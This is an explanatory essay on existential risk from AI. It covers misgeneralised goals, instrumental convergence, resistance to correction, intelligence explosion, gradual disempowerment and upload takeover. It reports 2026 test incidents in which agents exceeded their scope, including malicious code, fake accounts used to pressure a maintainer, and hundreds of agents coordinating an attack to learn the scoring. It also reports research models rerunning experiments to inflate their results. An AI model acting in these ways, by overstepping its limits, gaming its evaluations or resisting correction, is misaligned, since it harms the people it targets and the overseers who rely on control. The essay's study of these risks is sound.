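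A goal is wrongly learned when the developers reward the right thing but the system picks up a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Suppose a developer trains a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin always lies at the far right of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. If the developer later moves the coin, the program may run past it to the right-hand wall, skilfully jumping over every obstacle on the way.

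These two errors call for different safeguards. A careful reviewer might notice a wrongly specified goal by reading the instructions or the rule for giving rewards. The coin program's reward rule is correct, so reading it would not reveal the error. The developer would have to test the program in levels that separate the two goals, or examine its inner workings. Some of the most informative tests of a superintelligence, such as giving it a real opportunity to escape human control, would be too dangerous to run.

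Gallow suggests in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system developers train for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. This makes bizarre goals like sand-counting less plausible. But the calculator's goal was very close to what its makers intended, and it was still lethal because of what they left out.

Another common objection is that a superintelligence would understand what people meant. It would surely know, for example, that a mathematician who asks for a proof doesn't want to die for it. Müller and Cannon mention a version of this objection, the singularity paradox, in which people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

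The usual reply is that a system can understand an aim without adopting it, just as a con artist may understand exactly what a victim wants without wanting the victim to have it. In Häggström's version, the Go-playing system correctly works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but carries on because Go is its only goal.

This reply shows that understanding does not guarantee safety, but understanding may still help. In Bostrom's 2002 example, programmers give a machine its goal directly. Today's language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before developers train them to follow instructions, so the developers do not have to spell out every exception, but they still have to get the system to act on what it understands.

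### Why most goals make resources and survival useful

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five. An agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself. If someone changes its goal, it will stop working towards the old one, so it has a reason to protect the goal too. The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which are useful for almost any large project.

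None of this requires a fear of death or a love of wealth, and even a modest goal may be enough. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. It could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

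To find out how strong the tendency is, Gallow considers a superintelligence with randomly selected desires. Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy those desires. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the system chooses A:

EU(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W) × D(W)

Gallow assumes that the numbers are independent of each other, with the same average and a symmetrical spread. The system is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a power station and writing a poem.

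Differences appear when there are three or more options. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ × √(Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W)²). For an act with one certain outcome, this is σ. For an act with four equally likely outcomes, it is half of σ, because the good and bad outcomes tend to average out. Acts with a wider spread are more likely to have the highest or lowest expected utility. The system is therefore somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

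Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several steps. The first is towards the system keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two possibilities, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of all three possibilities come from the same distribution, keeping the desires is the better choice two times out of three. The second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If the system can take one prize now or wait to choose among nine others, the immediate prize will be its favourite only one time in ten.

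None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. In one of Gallow's examples, a system can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, a system with randomly selected desires will tend to prefer it. He concludes that instrumental convergence, on its own, gives at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

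Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly analyses one-off decisions, while the dangerous cases would involve a series of decisions. They add that his brief discussion of such series does not contradict the thesis. Their reply does not fully answer the roulette example.

A better reply is that developers do not select goals at random. Gallow accepts the assumption of random selection for the sake of argument. Random desires can include a desire to perform any act, whatever its results. Companies want systems that complete long projects, make money or answer difficult scientific questions, and all of these take time, computing power and access to information. Gallow's result is strong evidence against a claim about all possible goals, but weaker evidence against one about the goals developers are likely to produce.

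Researchers also disagree about how much power a system would seek. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the rest of his argument, a system compares its options, and seizing extreme power may serve its goal no better than acquiring a moderate amount. They answer that this depends on the goal. "Maximise pleasure" has no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight", and they expect commercial incentives to favour open-ended goals. Taking power might also have few downsides for a system far superior to humans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, and they consider it unsettled exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

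Goertzel objects instead that Bostrom treats a danger of machines designed to maximise rewards as a danger of AI in general. A system might instead act on a jumble of competing habits picked up in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this possibility but argue that such a system could still respond to incentives. They expect any AI with general abilities to be able to plan, because planning is widely useful, and a system that can plan can recognise the value of power. Many humans seek power even though they are not consistent maximisers either.

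### Why correction gets harder as capability grows

People usually correct software by switching it off and changing it. A system with a faulty goal would have a reason to prevent this, because the corrected version would no longer pursue that goal. A weak system can do little to stop its developers, but a more capable one can predict what they will check and find ways around their controls. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a teaching handout that maps his argument, says that limits on a superintelligence's abilities would be unreliable because it would probably see ways of affecting the world that people had missed.

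Such a system might also behave well as long as it depended on people. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates because that is the best way to calculate more digits of pi. If it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would immediately stop cooperating. Its earlier good behaviour would therefore not show whether its goal was good or bad.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational agent does not have to protect its goals. They reason that once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, a superintelligence could let people correct it without being irrational. But it might still resist, because it could foresee that a correction would make it less likely to achieve its present goal, and that may be enough to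 motivate it.

Häggström gives an example of a paperclip maximiser that would agree to have its goal corrected. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. The offer works only because the other AI is stronger, and humans might not have that advantage over a superintelligence.

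A more hopeful objection is that developers can correct weaker systems first and apply what they learn to stronger ones. How well this works is partly an empirical question.

### Evidence from current models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of several AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

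Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, as quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

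The model may have mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulated environment and asking the model about its scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

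Missing information therefore does not fully explain the behavior. The model could give the right answer about whom an attack would harm and still carry it out, which is a modest example of understanding without adopting. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which ordinary error played a larger part. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.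 This suggests that severe incidents were rare in its records, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

The independent evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. A wrongly learned goal might explain this interest in the scoring rather than the task, but so could a badly specified task.

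These incidents are good evidence that capable systems can skilfully do things their developers did not intend. They also give some support to instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access and information as means to something else. They don't show that any of the models has a stable final goal, or that it would seek survival or unlimited resources. The rates come from unusual tests, so they can't be applied to everyday use.

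It is harder to learn from current systems whether people could correct a superintelligence. People discovered these incidents and could still shut the agents down, but they might not be able to do either with a superintelligence. For the same reason, a perfect record in today's models would not prove that a far more capable system was safe.

### How far alignment training carries over

Anthropic's results offer some support for the hope that developers can correct systems one generation at a time. Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause in its training, but it found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and it suspects that changes to the training are responsible. AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the July scenario. However, they also more often said that they were being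 tested, so some of the improvement may depend on their recognising the test.

The training method seems to matter a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have thought the direct method had worked.

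Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some lessons can carry over well even if most do not. But a superintelligence would have to behave well when people could no longer correct it, a situation that its training could only imitate.

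## Takeover by a superintelligent system

A faulty goal and a takeover can each occur without the other. A superintelligence might have the goal of turning the planets into computing hardware but fail because it runs on an isolated machine and its owners switch it off in time. Another might seize control of the world on its owner's behalf, doing exactly what the owner asked.

The teaching handout *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists a premise called "superpower" alongside the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. The premise is that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people. It is included because the two theses would explain why a flawed system might want to take over, but not how it could.

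### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead over rivals large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Most leads are much smaller. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it had few at first, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

A government with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. Bostrom suggested several reasons: its leaders can't be sure an attack would succeed, they may gain little from ruling everyone else, and their subordinates may refuse to carry out the attack. He thought an AI might be less inhibited, because copies of a single system with the same goal could coordinate easily, and a system with an open-ended goal would always benefit from more resources.

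If the holder uses its advantage, it could become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level in the world, with no effective rival. A machine, a dictator or a democratic world government could each be a singleton. A singleton could end wars and arms races, but it would be an existential catastrophe if its goals were bad enough and nobody could ever change them.

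### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual explanation of how one system could get so far ahead comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

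In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in three steps. First, people will build an AI as intelligent as they are. Soon afterwards there will be an AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that, one as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows that a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed could prevent any of these steps.

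The argument that AI will go beyond human level depends on people reaching human-level AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a superintelligence by putting more effort into it. A method that improves with more computing power can be extended.

To get much further, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the gains could shrink with each generation. Suppose the first AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, that successor designs one 5% more intelligent, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements would never stop, but intelligence would level off about 21% above the first AI's.

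### How fast the level would rise

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. At first, people supply most of the effort. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system begins to contribute more than everyone else.

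A simple example begins after AI has taken over all the research, so that optimisation power is proportional to the AI's level of ability, *I*. Set the starting level at 1. If recalcitrance is constant and the growth rate is 0.7 a year, then:

d*I*/d*t* = 0.7 × *I*, so *I* = e<sup>0.7*t*</sup>

The level doubles about once a year and reaches e<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 33, after five years. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to the level, the growing difficulty of improving the system cancels out its growing ability, so the level rises by a steady 0.7 a year and reaches only 4.5 in the same period. Other assumptions give results very different from both.

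| How recalcitrance changes as the level rises | Level after *t* years | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7*t*) | 3.3 | Infinite after about 1.4 years |
| Stays constant | e<sup>0.7*t*</sup> | 2.0 | 33 |
| Rises in proportion | 1 + 0.7*t* | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Rises with the square of the level | √(1 + 1.4*t*) | 1.5 | 2.8 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so some physical limit would end the growth in the top row. The values in the lower three rows are close together after one year but far apart after five, so it may be hard to tell which path AI is on from a year or two of measurements, especially noisy ones.

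### Whether improvement gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

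Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. If AI did 80% of research work instantly while people did the remaining 20% at the old pace, research as a whole would be only five times as fast. Experiments also need chips and electricity, and a smarter researcher can't always replace these with thought.

But the chip example can also support the other side. Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold, far more than the number of researchers. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, as it does with ability in the example above, progress would have accelerated sharply. Human researchers take decades to train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its hardware allows.

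Thorstad answers that more computing power doesn't bring a proportionate gain in intelligence. For instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear growth in the ratings of chess programs. But on the usual chess scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten, so steady growth in the rating means exponential growth in those odds. Whether progress looks slow or explosive depends partly on the scale, and general intelligence has no agreed scale.

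Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate for long, but they are weaker reasons to rule out a takeover, because a takeover requires only a large enough lead over rivals. Nobody knows whether a level of 4.5 would be enough.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Experts have disagreed about how much AI will accelerate AI research. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, some thought the pace might increase dramatically, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Researchers have much more data now, though most of it concerns a few companies.

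Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight growth curves fitted four measures of ability. One curve was hyperbolic, meaning it becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the top row of the table. Three measures showed clear acceleration, and two straight lines fitted them best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This looks more like the result of a better method than of a feedback loop, although some accelerating curves also fitted well. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

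Epoch AI published that analysis in April. METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

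Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

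Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but he notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for one.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. However, a doubling of the pace shows only that effort has so far grown faster than difficulty, not that this will continue.

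The change is even sharper in OpenAI's data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in November, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

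A feedback loop is only one possible explanation. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. OpenAI's figures cover less than a year of the faster trend, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

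Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

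AI has done less well in direct tests of its ability as a researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

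Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their records include statements that this would inflate the results. People therefore had to check everything. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not match it, so carrying out an idea seems difficult, not just coming up with one. Owen and Bye nonetheless describe progress as exceptionally fast.

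*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because AI can greatly speed up researchers' daily coding and testing without being able to run a research project. But the formula's example assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet".

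### One leading project or many

A system that improves quickly gains a decisive advantage only if its rivals fall behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long online argument on this point from 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work.

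The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project, based on his 1962 proposal that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks, so competitors can copy whoever is ahead.

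Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He emphasised recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, while an AI that is better at research can do the next piece of research itself. Yudkowsky added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would gain more from early success than human teams with good tools.

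Bostrom's formula helps explain why they disagreed. Suppose a second project follows the leader's path six months behind. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the leader is 26% ahead after one year but only 8% ahead after five. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader stays about 42% ahead. If recalcitrance falls as capability rises, the leader is nearly five times as capable as its rival after 1.3 years. A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if growth were extremely fast, or if the leader used its advantage to sabotage the other project.

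AI companies today share some of what they learn and protect some of it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic, by contrast, told METR that it had removed details that could accelerate other developers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Automation might also weaken Hanson's point about small teams, because many copies of an AI inside one company could supply the thousands of insights that once required a large community.

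Many competing projects would not necessarily protect people, because rival systems might cooperate. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that AI agents can coordinate without permission. But those agents belonged to the same company, so the episode is weaker evidence that systems from different companies would cooperate.

### From intelligence to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a more capable AI would soon become powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan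 and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because companies and regulators will want evidence that a system is reliable.

They also question how much there is to gain from greater intelligence. A chess program can be far better than any human because everything relevant is on the board. Election forecasting leaves less room for improvement because much of the uncertainty lies in the world, not in the forecaster. They doubt that AI would greatly outperform trained people with good tools at forecasting or persuasion. They recommend managing the remaining danger with familiar engineering measures, such as monitoring AI systems, giving them only the access they need and building in automatic shutdowns.

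Slow adoption limits what people allow an AI to do, but a system that breaks into computers does not need their permission. In the incidents of July 2026, agents reached real companies' systems and created fake accounts. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy might not delay an intelligence explosion either, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as they have them. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic already does this to considerable effect.

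A system might also have worked reliably only because it still depended on people, as with Bostrom's pi-calculating machine. Still, the incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. People discovered and stopped the break-ins, and none of the agents gained anything like lasting power. To take over the world, an AI would need chips, electricity, and people or robots to maintain the hardware, and it would have to keep all of these while humans tried to take them away. Intelligence would help it get and keep these resources, but doing so would still take time.

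The position is most convincing for systems that are somewhat better than people at some tasks. It applies less to a superintelligence, which would also far outperform people at hacking, strategy and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an advantage is possible in many of these areas. No experiment has tested a superintelligence.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even in countries without fair elections. If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

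Suppose a government raises most of its revenue from AI companies and staffs its police and army with AI systems. It no longer depends on its citizens' wages, and strikes and protests lose much of their force. The companies use their wealth to influence the law, while AI-made news and entertainment shape what voters want. Each change makes the next one easier. A firm or country that kept people in charge might lose out to competitors that did not. People could lose control this way without any system secretly planning it, and there might be no clear date when it happened.

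One objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would foresee this and prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Every company might know that handing decisions to AI is dangerous for society and still fear being the only one to hold back. Governments have sometimes overcome such problems with taxes, treaties and regulation, so the outcome is not inevitable, but those remedies work only while people have enough influence to adopt them.

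Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI systems isn't disempowerment in itself, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A society that handed over most of its work could still be in charge if these remained effective. The loss would be existential only if every realistic way of restoring human influence disappeared.

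Gradual disempowerment requires only AI that is good enough and cheap enough to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, not a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that systems less capable than a superintelligence can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. A superintelligence would make the loss of influence harder to reverse, but dependence on ordinary AI might do the same if nobody remembered how to run a power grid or an army without it.

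Gradual disempowerment also requires different safeguards. Containing a dangerous model or correcting its goals would do little about a government that no longer needed its citizens. Addressing that problem would require limits on delegation, a wide distribution of income, and political rights that did not depend on people's usefulness. Gradual disempowerment is therefore distinct from takeover by a superintelligence in both mechanism and safeguards, even if both end with humanity permanently losing control. It is closer to the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, in which changing one party's behaviour makes little difference.

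## Takeover by an uploaded mind that improves itself

An upload could seize control of the world without having a faulty goal. If engineers uploaded an ambitious chemist, the program would share her ambition, and they could copy it, speed it up or edit it like any other software. Bostrom's 2002 scenario of a transcending upload, which improves itself until it far exceeds everyone else, has five premises:

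1. An upload keeps the original person's values and skills.
2. Because an upload is software, people can speed it up, copy it and edit it.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find.
4. One upload gets far ahead of everybody else.
5. That upload shuts the others out.

The fifth premise concerns the upload's character rather than the technology. Bostrom says only that an upload determined to stop other people from uploading might succeed. A more generous person might share the technology with everyone, so the outcome depends partly on whom the engineers choose to scan.

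The first premise is less secure than it sounds, because a lasting emulation needs both a map of the brain's connections and the rules by which experience changes them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the effect of getting these rules slightly wrong to long-term drug use. The upload would probably be coherent and recognisable, but its emotions and personality would drift from the original's.

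*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a related problem, in which developers who can't measure some part of the brain might use machine learning to fill the gap. The result could behave just like the person for thirty seconds but become more alien as it learned. An upload might therefore have the chemist's values on its first day and different values a year later, even if nobody deliberately edited it.

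### Speed, copies and feedback

A computer that ran the chemist's mind at 1,000 times human speed would complete a year of her thinking in under nine hours. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon points out that a four-year lead over a rival would become 4,000 years of working time. She presents this as an opportunity because the leader could spend the time on careful safety measures, but an upload that wanted power could use the time just as well to pursue it.

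Such speeds may be out of reach. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would run at up to about five times human speed, so a year of thought would take about ten weeks, and that it would need at least 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A million copies at that speed would need at least ten billion chips. Slow hardware would at least make the change more gradual, which is why Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while hardware is still slow.

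Shulman explained how the third premise could work in a guest post in the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published. He defined *s* as the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulation, *h* as the amount of hardware a project has, and *e* as the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Because *e* depends on what the project has learned so far:

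d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Research makes emulation more efficient, so the same hardware can run more uploaded researchers, who do more research. Extra hardware speeds up the process. For example, if 1,000 people worked for five years to produce the first affordable upload, they would have put in 5,000 researcher-years. If a government then gave the project enough hardware to run a million copies at ordinary human speed, the copies would add another 5,000 in less than two days.

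This calculation generously assumes that all researcher-years are equally useful. A million copies of one engineer have the same blind spots, and experiments on real brain tissue take just as long when the researchers are uploads. Shulman expected the number and quality of the workers to outweigh diminishing returns, but he did not estimate how quickly returns would diminish.

Hanson objected mainly to the fourth premise. He argued that cheap uploads would make a company rich, but other rich investors could pay for research too. If the company used its uploads as researchers, it would give up the income from renting them out. Shulman answered that the first company would get far more research for its money than its rivals, because only it would know how to run an upload for less than a human salary. He also thought any government that understood the technology would nationalise the company.

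If Shulman is right about nationalisation, the leader is more likely to be a state than a lone egoist. In his scenario, a government scans only able and loyal people and tests their copies exhaustively. Some copies run military robots and watch the population, while others work on improving themselves, until the group can extend its control to the rest of the world. Hanson thought this reasoning resembled the paranoia that starts wars. He expected uploads to displace competitors through lower costs, as most new technologies do, and firms and countries to adopt them for profit.

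### Shulman's argument about loyal copies

Shulman's state would need its copies to stay loyal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour loyal groups even if nobody set out to build an army. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, as a worker bee dies defending its hive.

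People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An employer could save an uploaded accountant who was rested and interested, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new version after the accountant had read the files, and copy that one.

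This method requires an enormous number of deletions. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Shulman gives several reasons to think some people would accept it. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do.

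With willing copies, a company could also improve its workforce by experiment. It could teach thousands of copies of one upload by different methods, test them, copy the best performer to make the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the company would need to be able to delete those copies.

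The same techniques could produce reliable loyalty. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so an organisation could test some of them with staged temptations and inspect their software, then trust the others. Experience might gradually change a copy's loyalties, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted before that happened.

The last step is competition. If uploads are cheap to copy, employers will make more of them until wages fall to the cost of the hardware they run on. A group with even a small advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for that hardware, and uploads who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman mentions estimates that an economy of uploads might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon be strong enough to disarm one that didn't.

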